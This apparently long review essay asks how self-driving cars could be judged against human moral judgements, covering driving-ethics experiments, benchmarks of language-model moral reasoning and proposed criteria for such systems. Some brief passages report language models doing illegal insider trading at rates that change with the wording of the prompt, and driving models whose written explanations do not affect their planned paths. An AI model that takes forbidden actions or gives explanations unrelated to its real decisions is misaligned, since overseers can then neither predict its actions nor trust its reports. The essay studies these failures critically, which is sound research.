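Pflanzer and colleagues (2025) were the first to test the model on traffic, in *Morality on the road*. They recruited 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy and gave each two short stories. In one, a parent is late for the school run and reaches a traffic light that has just turned yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up to beat the red, and either gets the child to school on time or has a minor collision. In the other, a man who is either kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet and either obeys or ignores a stop sign. Participants rated the driver's conduct from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

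All three components affected the ratings, and rule-keeping had the largest effect. Stories in which the driver kept the rule scored 2.73 points higher on average than those in which the driver broke it. This result comes largely from the school run story. The components explained so little of the ratings for the cat story that Pflanzer and colleagues dropped it from a second round of analysis.

In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 457 professional ethicists recruited through a bioethics journal. They used nearly the same stories, but about half of the ethicists read them and the rest watched them as computer-generated video clips. In a second study, 146 university students with no training in moral philosophy stood in a room with a 360-degree screen and judged 15 clips each. The researchers added three scenarios to the original two,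 including one in which a driver must yield to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road.

The table gives each component's effect in points on the ten-point scale. The students' figures are based on how acceptable they personally found the conduct. The first figure for the philosophers is calculated from the test statistic that Pflanzer and colleagues report, because they do not state the difference.

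| Difference between stories | Philosophers, text | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, surround video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good driver rather than bad | 2.07 | 1.06 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| Rule kept rather than broken | 2.73 | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| No collision rather than collision | 1.08 | 1.97 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Only the effect of the driver's character is large and positive throughout. Character influenced these judgements more than anything else, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a car by its conduct alone. But the clips opened with striking scenes of cruelty to a child or a dog, whereas a pedestrian at a crossing usually doesn't know how a driver treats his children. Cecchini and colleagues accept that these scenes may have exaggerated the effect.

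The strangest result is the −1.37, which means that ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule higher than drivers who kept it. The philosophers had done the opposite a year earlier with nearly the same texts. Cecchini and colleagues did not expect this and say they have no compelling explanation. Perhaps the readers saw running a stop sign as a breach of convention rather than a moral wrong, or imagined circumstances that excused it. The researchers also discarded 339 of their 796 original participants, mostly for incomplete or careless answers, which was a reasonable precaution but made the sample much smaller.

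### The same drive, read and watched

The difference between text and video matters for anyone collecting human judgements as a target for a car. Suppose a company wants to know which of two drives people find better. In drive A, the driver breaks a traffic rule and nothing happens. In drive B, the driver follows the rule and has a minor collision.

For the ethicists who read the stories, breaking the rule raises a drive's score by 1.37 points and avoiding the collision raises it by 1.97, so drive A scores 3.34 points higher than the other drive. For those who watched the video, breaking the rule lowers the score by 1.66 points and avoiding the collision raises it by only 0.13, so drive A scores 1.53 points lower. The two groups came from the same pool of ethicists, but they would rank the drives in opposite orders.

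This sum is only an illustration, because it adds up the average effects and ignores interactions, in which one component changes the influence of another. In the school-run story, for example, Pflanzer and colleagues found that keeping the rule raised a caring parent's score by about 3.2 points and an abusive parent's by only 1.8. The actual gap between drives A and B could therefore be larger or smaller than the sum.

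Even so, a company that collected written judgements could train its cars towards drive A, while a rival that used video could train its cars towards drive B, and both could truthfully claim to have followed the experts. Video has the advantage of being closer to what a bystander sees, but a minor collision may have made little impression after a scene of child abuse, and it seems unlikely that ethicists are really indifferent to collisions. It would be sensible to collect judgements in both formats and treat a case as unsettled where they conflict.

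The drives also end differently, and the stories reveal how, whereas a car must choose on the basis of risk without knowing the outcome. People tend to judge an unlucky driver as more careless than a lucky one who took the same risk, an effect that philosophers call moral luck. A company that trained its cars on such judgements would be training them on hindsight. Pflanzer and colleagues list this among the limits of their study. The remedy is to ask people about the manoeuvre and its risks before they learn the outcome.

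The wording of a question can also affect people's judgements. All these participants rated how acceptable the conduct was to them personally and how acceptable it was for society. The ethicists' two ratings were so close that the researchers averaged them. The students' ratings differed more, averaging 5.69 for personal acceptability and 5.18 for social acceptability. A regulator would have to decide whether it wanted people's own opinions or their sense of what society accepts.

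### Do moral theories make a difference?

Neither research team found that people's preferred moral theory significantly changed the weight they gave to character, rules or outcomes. Both teams used a questionnaire about what matters to participants in moral questions to test whether convinced deontologists cared more about the traffic light and consequentialists more about the dented car.

The ethicists provide better evidence than the philosophers. Only 37 of the 274 philosophers counted as deontologists, too few to reveal a modest difference, whereas the ethicists divided into three groups of nearly equal size. Among the students, a further statistical comparison strongly favoured the explanation in which theory had no effect. Oddly, the students classed as deontologists rated rule-breaking slightly higher than rule-keeping. The questionnaire is a weakness because the ethicists' answers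 did not fit its three categories very well.

Cecchini and colleagues conclude that ethicists converge on everyday traffic, which would make it feasible to base a car's decisions on shared judgements. A designer would not need to settle the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians before asking people about overtaking. But groups with different theories may agree on average while their members still disagree individually. Pflanzer and colleagues saw more variation within each theoretical camp than between camps. Even in the school-run story, the features of the story and the reader's theory together accounted for only about half of the variation in ratings. Much of the rest presumably came from differences between individual philosophers, which matter if the car's decisions have to be acceptable to all of them.

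### Do people judge cars as they judge drivers?

Every driver in the ADC studies was human, so the results apply to self-driving cars only if people judge them as they judge human drivers. Earlier research on this was mixed. Malle and colleagues found that people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. Other researchers found that people blamed cars more than drivers. Surveys about what a driver or a car ought to do in a crash have tended to find similar answers for both.

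Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, compared how people judge the same actions by human drivers and self-driving vehicles. In the scenarios, a vehicle on a narrow road suddenly meets an obstacle and one, two or five pedestrians. It can hit the obstacle, killing the person in the vehicle, or hit the pedestrians. Some participants read that a person was driving and others that the vehicle drove itself. They saw which action was taken and rated it from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

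In the first experiment, with 360 people, human drivers averaged 3.64 and self-driving cars 3.18. The gap appeared regardless of what the vehicle did or how many pedestrians there were. The second experiment, with 755 people, found a similar gap, 3.39 against 2.86. It also included a self-driving car whose driving system was named Alina. This car did exactly the same thing as the unnamed one but scored 3.11, closing nearly half of the gap.

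People still ranked the actions in the same order for drivers and cars. They preferred saving the pedestrians to saving the person inside, and this preference grew with the number of pedestrians. Signs of subtler differences in the first experiment, such as special credit for a human driver who sacrifices himself, did not reappear in the larger second one. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people have a general bias in favour of human drivers but apply the same principles to drivers and cars. They suggest the bias may arise because people dislike machines making life-and-death decisions or find it easier to put themselves in a driver's place.

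If the same pattern holds in ordinary traffic, an engineer could use judgements of human drivers to learn which of two manoeuvres people prefer, but not whether they would accept the better one from a car. In the second experiment, when the vehicle killed the person inside to save a single pedestrian, the human driver scored 3.79 and the unnamed car 3.24. If the pass mark were the scale's midpoint of 3.5, the driver would pass and the car would fail for the same action. Testers should also avoid giving the car a name like Alina, because names raise approval without changing how the car drives.

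These were all crash dilemmas, so it is still an assumption that the pattern holds in ordinary traffic. The effect of character is especially hard to transfer to an ADS, which cannot be an abusive parent, for example. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read character into how a car accelerates, brakes or gives way at junctions, but they have not yet tested this.

### Asking the same person twice

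People expect moral opinions to be steadier than tastes. Someone who condemns capital punishment on Monday and defends it on Tuesday has to explain the change, unlike someone who orders pasta one day and pizza the next. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested whether people meet this expectation. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later, they answered the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

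Participants gave a different rating the second time in 49 per cent of cases. Many of these shifts were small, but in 14 per cent of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched between thinking the agent should act and thinking it should not. That share ranged from 8 per cent for one dilemma to 20 per cent for another. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that people kept the same pattern of answers and 0 that the first week's ratings did not help predict the second week's. An earlier study of similar dilemmas found the same correlation. Questionnaires about moral reasoning and general moral principles have given correlations from 0.44 to 0.82, so the instability does not seem unique to trolley problems.

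Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled each time so that people would not recognise them. On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one 6 to 20 per cent of the time.

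People changed their judgements more often when the comparison was harder. They were fairly steady when seven of the eight listed features favoured one patient, but much less steady when four favoured each. The cyclist case looks more like the second kind, because safety, law, courtesy and delay favour different actions.

Keswani and colleagues also found that simple models trained to predict each person's choices had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for unstable participants than for stable ones. Some unstable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had reached a considered view or were bored, while others seemed to vary at random. A car should follow a genuine change of mind but ignore an answer that someone gave because she was tired. Researchers cannot tell these apart from choices alone, so they would also have to ask people for their reasons.

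None of these studies measured how consistently people judge everyday driving. The Moral Machine drew its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice, and the ADC studies did not repeat their stories to the same person. Drivers may judge overtaking more consistently than they judge who should get a kidney, because they overtake every week, or less consistently, because less is at stake and they give it less thought. A useful test would follow *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier kidney study that measured both how much people agreed with each other and how much each person agreed with their own earlier answers.

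### The limits of agreement

Disagreement among judges limits how closely any car can match their judgements, however good its software. Suppose 100 judges watch a car come up behind a cyclist, and 70 want it to pass while 30 want it to wait. The car can't do both, so the highest agreement it can reach is 70 per cent, by passing.

A car's best possible score for a scene is the percentage of judges who favour the most popular choice, and its best possible score for a whole test is the average of these percentages over all the scenes. In a test with ten scenes, for example, 95 per cent of the judges might want the same thing in five scenes, 80 per cent in three and 55 per cent in two. The best possible score would then be 82.5 per cent. A car that scored 80 per cent would be close to the maximum on this test, but the same score would be poor if the judges had been unanimous.

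When a group of judges splits 70 to 30, a car that sides with the majority has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen judge, while two randomly chosen judges have only a 58 per cent chance (0.7² + 0.3²) of agreeing with each other. A figure for the car's agreement with human judges therefore means little unless the tester also reports how often the judges agreed among themselves.

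A tester could avoid the limit by comparing the car only with the majority's verdict. The car could then get full marks, but in a close case the verdict depends partly on who is on the panel. If the public divides 55 to 45, about one in three randomly chosen panels of 21 will side with the minority. This method also counts the views of the other 45 per cent as errors, even though they may have good reasons.

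Some apparent disagreement arises because people answer the same question differently at different times. By Keswani and colleagues' figures, even a system that had perfectly learned someone's usual answers would fail to match 6 to 20 per cent of the answers that person actually gave. Asking each judge the same question several times partly solves this problem, because random variation tends to cancel out and the disagreement that remains is real.

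More repetition will not remove a steady difference between groups, such as the one between rural drivers and non-drivers in Norfolk over crossing road markings. Even a temporary change of viewpoint can shift people's answers. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Frank and colleagues prompted people to imagine a crash as a passenger or as a pedestrian. Those who took the passenger's view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, though most would still have saved him.

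When groups disagree, the result can depend on who is chosen to judge. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers want the car to cross the solid line and pass the cyclist, and 80 per cent of non-drivers want it to wait. A panel of 50 drivers and 50 non-drivers would be tied, and adding ten more drivers would produce a majority for crossing.

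## Should the car reason about right and wrong as people do?

Supporters of moral competence rest their case mainly on situations that nobody planned for. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A self-driving car will meet situations that its designers and testers did not foresee.
2. It will do something in each of them, and what it does ought to be morally acceptable.
3. Human verdicts on past cases do not settle a new case, because different policies can fit all the past verdicts and still disagree about the new one.
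4. The reasons behind those verdicts do settle it, or at least rule out most of the options.
5. So the car has to track the reasons, and matching the verdicts is not enough.

The number of possible situations makes the first premise hard to dispute. Suppose engineers describe an overtaking scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the road is wet and whether the cyclist is a child. Those features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, so a panel that judged a thousand scenes would cover less than 0.1% of them. Reasons make the problem manageable. If every feature counted for or against passing by a fixed amount, 20 weights would be enough to give a verdict on every scene. Features also affect one another's importance, but adjusting for every pair would take only 190 more numbers.

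### An ambulance behind the cyclist

Suppose the two cars on the road with the solid line have waited behind every cyclist so far. One follows a single rule, and the other weighs risk, delay and law. A panel of judges has approved of the waiting each time. Now an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind.

None of the panel's verdicts involved an ambulance, so they fit both "always wait" and "wait unless the delay endangers somebody". The panel's reasons distinguish the two policies. If the judges approved of waiting because a passenger's lost minutes did not justify breaking the law, a patient's life might justify it. The line is there to prevent head-on collisions, and the opposite lane is empty. The cyclist still needs as much room as before, so the car should not squeeze past, even for an ambulance. A car that always waited would continue at the cyclist's speed. A car that tracked the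 panel's reasons might pass the cyclist with a wide margin and pull in further on, or pull over at once if that let the ambulance through sooner.

Designers foresee ambulances, and the British draft principles mention the emergency services. An engineer could add an exception for sirens, but the rider might be a wobbling child, or a police officer ahead might be waving traffic back, and the engineer would then need to add further exceptions. The car could instead stop whenever it meets something unfamiliar. That is often sensible, but stopping in the lane may be the worst choice when an ambulance is behind.

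The car should also ignore facts that give it no reason to act differently. An ambulance returning to its station with its siren off should not affect how it drives, and neither should the colour of the cyclist's jacket. A car is reason-responsive if it changes its behaviour when, and only when, the relevant human reasons change.

The argument gives good grounds for wanting this property in a car, but it does not show that the software must reason its way to each decision. A trained network might respond correctly to sirens, cyclists and road markings without containing anything that an engineer could identify as a reason. A supporter of the consistency standard could therefore accept all four premises and require agreement with human judgement in new cases as well as old ones. The remaining dispute is about evidence, because nobody can test a million combinations before a car goes on sale.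 Supporters of competence think that knowing how a car reaches its decisions would justify more confidence about the untested combinations.

### Telling competence from imitation

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, describe how researchers might gather such evidence about language models. UAB gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision that nobody should hand to a model without such evidence. Freire and colleagues summarise three difficulties that Haas's team identified.

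One difficulty, the facsimile problem, is that familiar cases cannot show whether a model is reasoning or imitating, because both give the same answer. The ambulance case would be a good test of a driving network only if the network's training recordings contained no similar scene, which is hard to check in a very large collection.

Haas and colleagues call the next difficulty moral multidimensionality. A moral judgement depends on many interacting considerations, some of which are not moral. A wet road has no moral significance in itself, but it lengthens braking distances and so changes how closely a considerate driver would follow. A siren makes it more important to avoid delay and less important to obey the painted line. A tester who varied one factor at a time could miss such interactions.

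The last of the three problems, and the most serious according to Freire and colleagues, is the pluralism of language models. A model can produce answers from several incompatible moral standpoints without having a stable one of its own. Asked about the cyclist, it might apply strict rules in one conversation and consider only outcomes in the next. Any panel of people includes both views, but a car whose standpoint depended on chance differences in wording would treat similar cases differently.

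The wording of a dilemma can greatly change what a model does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing, and it has instructions to wait for legal review before intervening. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran the basic dilemma 100 times for each combination. With the stakes held fixed, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. Most shifts were smaller, but no model behaved coherently in all three jobs.

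Libert and colleagues measure competence from behaviour alone, using four conditions that translate easily to driving:

- Rewording or other irrelevant variation should not change the decision.
- As one danger grows, the decision may switch once but should not switch back. If an oncoming lorry is closer, a car that was already waiting should not decide to pass.
- The same situation should not produce opposite decisions on different runs.
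- The system should not choose an option that is worse for everyone when a better one is available and permitted.

A car that never crosses a solid line would meet the first three conditions perfectly. It would fail the fourth if a police officer waved it across to clear the road and everyone involved wanted it to go. So competence requires coherent behaviour, but a very crude rule can supply most of it.

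*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to an earlier stage of judgement. It tests whether a model picks out the same morally relevant features when an irrelevant detail changes. This avoids a circularity in much current testing, where one language model marks another's moral reasoning, so the marker needs the competence that the test is meant to detect.

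### The five abilities

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities and tested each of them. In the case of the cyclist and the ambulance, they would be:

1. identifying the morally relevant features, such as the siren, the cyclist and the empty lane;
2. judging how important each of them is;
3. explaining why each one matters, for example that a delay could harm a patient;
4. combining these reasons into an overall judgement about what to do;
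5. noticing what further information would help, such as whether the road is clear beyond the next bend.

In the first experiment, six language models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 short moral stories taken from earlier research. Another 590 people, none of them experts, compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any of the five abilities, and GPT-4o did better on four.

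Those stories contained few irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" that draw attention to what matters. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore prepared 12 unpublished stories that mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones, and removed the morally loaded language. They also added answers from professional philosophers. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features, and two did worse at weighing them. There were no significant differences in giving reasons or reaching conclusions, and the philosophers did no better than anyone else.

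The gaps were modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest model at identifying features, and its score implies that an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about 41 per cent of the time. The researchers had also chosen the best of several human answers to each story, which made the human side harder to beat. All six models are now several generations old, so the result is poor evidence about current ones. The lesson about testing still holds, and it is very important for cars because their cameras record streets full of parked vans, shop signs and pedestrians, with no labels to show which ones matter.

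### The dispute over MoReBench

A larger test, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), has produced a sharper disagreement. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a marking scheme in which professional philosophers list and weight the points a good analysis should cover. Models write an analysis of each dilemma, and another model judges whether it covers each point. Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent, which looked like a serious weakness.

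Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the test underestimated the models. Lazar had co-written two of the sceptical studies, including the one with the five abilities. The philosophers had written marking schemes listing what matters in each dilemma, but the models had to write essays, which may reasonably leave some points out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write marking schemes too, and checked how much of the philosophers' schemes the models' schemes covered in 100 dilemmas.

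| Model | Score for its essay (%) | Philosophers' points covered by its own scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

They also found fault with the philosophers' schemes. The instructions required each point to be general enough that most good answers would include it, but they judged that 44 per cent of the 11,450 points did not meet this requirement. After they had those points rewritten, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

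The reanalysis is good evidence that the original scores were too low, but weaker evidence that the models are skilled. A language model, GPT-5.4, decided which points were too specific and proposed the new wording, and a second model reviewed the changes. Small models also did suspiciously well. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and after the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 per cent against GPT-5.4's 89.9. It seems more likely that a long list of sensible considerations is easy to produce and that the rewritten points are easy to satisfy than that small models are really that good at moral analysis.

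Zhu and Lazar accept that their method does not test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it. That matters most for a car, which must choose a manoeuvre based on its reasons. There is also no human score to compare with the models' 60 to 75 per cent, because nobody had philosophers write essays to be marked under the same scheme.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, make a different criticism of MoReBench. A model can earn marks by mentioning a consideration without using it, and the benchmark's length-adjusted scoring rewards terse answers that reveal little reasoning. Their group, the RIET Lab, later ran into a related problem when it tested whether twelve leading models could apply moral principles. Follow-up experiments suggested that output format and task framing explained a large share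 of the low scores.

Both sides now have evidence that scores depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and mark the answers. The claim that language models are bad at listing moral considerations has held up poorly. It is still unclear whether they weigh those considerations properly and then act on them.

### From language models to cars

These results about language models matter for driving because some driving systems now use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce a planned path, often with a written explanation. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, along with three general models that handle images and text, on recorded street scenes from Boston and Singapore. It sorted what was visible by its effect on the car. A green light affects the car now, a pedestrian at the kerb could affect it within moments, and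 a parked car off to the side does not affect it. It then tested whether the models could distinguish these cases, with questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red.

The questions were about causes rather than morality, but a system that cannot tell whether the pedestrian or the parked car matters to its driving can hardly give the pedestrian's safety proper weight. The best model, a general one, answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent expected from guessing.

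Training for driving made performance worse. Four driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general models that shared the same language component. The researchers also tested fairly small models, with around eight billion parameters. A large general model's high score on moral reasoning is therefore weak evidence about a driving model, even one from the same family.

A good written explanation would still be valuable if it showed why the car drove as it did. An inspector could read that the car left extra room because the cyclist was wobbling, and conclude that it had done so for the right reason. Chembu and colleagues found two reasons for doubt.

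If understanding a scene helped a model plan its path, the models with more correct answers should have had smaller errors in their planned paths. But the correlation between correct answers and path errors was only −0.1, where −1 would mean a perfect link of this kind and 0 would mean none. With only 13 models, that figure is imprecise. A standard calculation puts the true value between about −0.6 and 0.5, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

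The other, more direct ground is a test on a single scene, in which the researchers replaced the models' written reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres. The driving model Alpamayo-1.5 planned the same path whichever text it received, and so did another model, OpenREAD, as long as it could see the images.

The experiment shows that a car can produce a sensible moral explanation that has no effect on its driving. It covers only one scene, so it cannot show how often this happens, and other models may differ. Alpamayo-1.5 may still respond to good reasons in some other way, since the images of the cyclist, rather than the text, may affect its path. To find out, an inspector would have to change the scene itself, for example by adding the ambulance, and see whether the car drives differently.

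Another result suggests that models plan less accurately when given new facts about a scene. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths in the scenes as recorded, with an average error of 0.68 metres. When a question described a change to the scene, the average distance between its planned path and the reference path rose to 2.90 metres. The researchers had to construct those reference paths because no one had driven the altered scenes. The models also read about the change rather than seeing it, so the test may exaggerate the difficulty.

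### Human psychology and good reasons

A car that reasons "as people do" could be one that reaches its judgements by something like the human psychological process, with its feelings and shortcuts. It could also be one that responds to good reasons, by whatever process, which is all that moral competence requires. Such a car would give the cyclist's safety and the patient's need the importance they deserve.

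Kilov and colleagues use arithmetic to illustrate the difference between predicting people's answers and answering correctly. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would sometimes answer, wrongly, that division always makes numbers smaller, because many people believe it does.

Kierans and colleagues state the distinction more formally. One task is to predict P(j | q, π), the probability that a population π will give the judgement j on a moral question q. The other is to produce a judgement and a valid argument for it, starting from the principles of a moral theory T and the relevant features of the case. A system can succeed at either task and fail at the other. It might correctly predict that 70 per cent of people would pass the cyclist but be unable to justify passing, or it might construct a sound argument for waiting that most people would reject.

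The second task is difficult in its own way because someone must choose a moral theory. Kierans and colleagues point out that there are validated questionnaires for measuring what people value, but no shared data showing what each moral theory requires in particular cases. An engineer who wants a car to respond to good reasons therefore has no standard reference for what those reasons are.

### Objections to a car that reasons

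Some people object that a car cannot be a moral agent. Freire and colleagues accept that current language models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Human moral judgement also draws on emotion, bodily experience and growing up among other people. A car's software has nothing at stake, whereas a driver who injures a cyclist may feel guilty for years.

These are reasons not to give a car a human moral psychology, but software may still be able to recognise a cyclist's vulnerability and give it proper weight. The way people talk about such cars can also be dangerous. Freire and colleagues cite Petersen and Almor's finding that describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument affects how people divide responsibility between the system and its makers. A company that called its car morally competent might find it easier to blame the car.

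Another objection is that human reasoning contains biases that nobody should copy. People excuse lucky drivers, and they judge a self-driving car more kindly if it has a name. A car that emulated human psychology would inherit these biases, unlike one that responded only to good reasons. In practice, the two approaches are hard to separate because the training data come from people. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Cheung and colleagues that found amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions.

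Someone also has to decide which human habits are biases. If drivers leave less room for cyclists who wear helmets, they could be acting on a prejudice about who needs care or on a considered judgement about risk. Supporters of the consistency standard face the same question when they specify whose judgement counts as sound, so the objection does not favour them over supporters of competence.

A more practical worry is that moral reasoning might take too long. At 30 mph, a car travels about 27 metres in two seconds, and it might hit someone while the system is still reasoning. Human drivers rely on habits they formed earlier when they face an emergency, and engineers can likewise do much of the moral reasoning before the car sets out. Most emergencies also need little moral reasoning, since braking well is best for everyone. The car may have more time in less urgent situations, such as half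 a minute to decide what to do behind a cyclist.

This reply does not cover an emergency that is both sudden and morally unfamiliar. In such an emergency, the car has neither a prepared answer nor time to work one out, so it needs a simple default, such as braking in its lane. Supporters of competence have to accept that the car's reasoning will sometimes come too late to help in the kind of case their argument is based on.

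The objection from law applies even to a car that responds only to good reasons. If a car may cross a solid line whenever it finds sufficient reason, other road users and the police cannot be sure when it will. This is a serious concern because Libert and colleagues report that paraphrasing a scenario can change how often a language model engages in illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points. Whether a car stops at a red light should not depend on anything comparable to a change in wording.

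Engineers could restrict the car's reasoning to choosing among lawful manoeuvres and a short list of exceptions. This would make the car more predictable, but in an emergency missing from the list, it would again wait behind the cyclist.

Still, breaking a rule for a good reason can be predictable. Anyone who hears the siren can guess why a driver has crossed the line. The models in these experiments are unpredictable because their decisions change with wording, which should not affect them. They lack competence, so their failure does not show that a competent car would be erratic. But a regulator has to assess cars built with existing technology, and it would have good grounds to refuse one whose obedience to traffic law depended on such a model's judgement.

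## Is it enough that the car reliably matches human judgement?

A regulator who distrusts a car's reasoning can ignore it and look only at how the car drives, which is all the consistency standard tests. Its supporters argue first that the danger to a cyclist depends on how closely the car passes her, whether the software gave great weight to her safety or doesn't represent cyclists at all.

Auditors can also measure conduct from the records it leaves, and human drivers get their licences largely on the basis of conduct. An examiner passes a candidate who gives way when she should, without asking whether she did it out of concern for pedestrians or fear of failing.

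A regulator who judges a car by its conduct also doesn't have to decide whether the car understands anything. Some philosophers hold that self-driving cars should stay off public roads because nobody could hold the cars responsible for what they do. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) reply that a car only has to approximate the behaviour of a proper moral agent, and that it will do so more consistently than people do.

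The comparison with licensing is the weakest part of this case. An examiner can learn a lot from one short drive because the candidate is a person. Someone who waits for a pedestrian with a pushchair will almost certainly wait for one in a wheelchair, so the examiner doesn't need to test both. A car might recognise pushchairs but not wheelchairs. A regulator who assumes nothing about how the car works therefore has to test many more situations than a driving examiner.

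The argument from harm is also incomplete. The next cyclist's safety depends on what the car does next, which its past record alone doesn't establish. Supporters of the consistency standard therefore need some reason to expect the good conduct to continue.

### Ten criteria and a bus

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, develops a version of this position for language models that make morally important decisions. He assumes that they have no moral understanding and judges them by whether they reliably behave much as a human moral agent would, which includes responding to morally relevant facts, accepting correction and giving satisfactory explanations. He calls such behaviour a functional kind of moral competence, though under the stricter definition it is moral performance.

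Brophy thinks that older criteria, such as full transparency and strict predictability, suit programs with explicit rules. A language model's decision emerges from billions of parameters, and nobody can point to the ones that hold its reason. He proposes ten criteria instead:

| Criterion | What the system should do | How Brophy would assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act in line with widely accepted moral principles and norms | People, including expert panels, rate its responses to varied dilemmas |
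| Context sensitivity | Adjust to the morally relevant details of a situation | The same ratings, for fit with the context |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values and resist biases in its data | Audits of training data, stress tests, comparison of outputs with the values |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own uncertainty | Ethically ambiguous questions |
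| Systemic resilience | Keep behaving well under attack, strain or unexpected inputs | Deliberate attacks and heavy loads |
| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it | Results on other criteria, user surveys, observed reliance |
| Corrigibility | Change when people correct it | Speed and effectiveness of the change |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions | Clarity, consistency and usefulness of its explanations |
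| Functional autonomy | Handle complex tasks without constant supervision | How often people have to step in |
| Moral imagination | Find sound responses to new dilemmas and question flawed norms | Qualitative assessment on unfamiliar problems |

He illustrates them with an imaginary public bus run by a language model. When a passenger in a wheelchair boards, no fixed waiting time suits both a quiet stop and a busy junction in the snow. A context-sensitive bus would adjust its wait to the passenger and the conditions. If it did this regularly, it would show moral concordance. Its operator could correct it if it misjudged what local people expected.

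Moral concordance requires only that the system's conduct fall within the range of ethically defensible human responses, not that it match any particular judge's answer. A car behind a cyclist might then be free either to wait or to pass with a wide margin. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement among a panel of judges, but someone has to decide where the defensible range ends.

Brophy's view of self-consistency is harder to accept. He argues that rigid consistency conflicts with sensitivity to context, which is true if rigid consistency means applying one rule everywhere. But he also tolerates random variation in the choices made in seemingly identical situations. If chance decides whether a wheelchair user gets enough time to board, the bus is treating her arbitrarily, even if it performs well on average.

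Partial transparency raises a similar difficulty. Brophy accepts "sound confabulation", an explanation produced after the decision that justifies it well but may not describe what caused it. He thinks such explanations can build trust and help developers find "moral bugs", but they are poor tools for the second purpose. Suppose the bus pulls away early because its cameras failed to detect the wheelchair, but the explanation it generates is that the other passengers had a train to catch. The engineers would start looking for the fault in the wrong place.

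Brophy anticipates the objection that this is "moral fakery". He accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person without being one, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that people, too, often make a moral judgement first and find the reasons afterwards, and that requiring real understanding would rule out most advanced AI, which companies are already deploying. Deployment is no evidence that the AI is ready. The comparison with the actor is a better argument, but it depends heavily on the actor being reliable. An actor follows a script, so his performance may not show how he would act in an emergency the script doesn't cover.

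Brophy put his scenarios to ChatGPT-4o and found its answers impressive, but describing how to run a bus is much easier than running one. He also concedes that existing tools cannot measure several of his criteria with any precision. The criteria are a plausible list of what to test, but there is no evidence yet that any system would pass.

### The moral Turing test

In Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, a computer passes if judges cannot distinguish its answers from a person's. The philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, partly to avoid disagreements about which ethical theory is right. The judges would discuss only morality with a hidden person and machine. If they could not identify the machine more often than by chance, it would count as a moral agent by that criterion.

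A machine could talk well about morality and still behave badly, so Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a test of actions. The judges would read descriptions of what a person and a machine had actually done, with all identifying clues removed. But they might still recognise the machine because it behaved better than people do. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit would be easy to spot, and would fail for that reason. The three therefore suggested a comparative moral Turing test, in which the judges say whether either agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if they don't judge it less moral than the person.

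A version for cars would be easy to design. Judges could watch two anonymous drives past a cyclist, one by a careful human and one by an ADS, and say which driver behaved worse.

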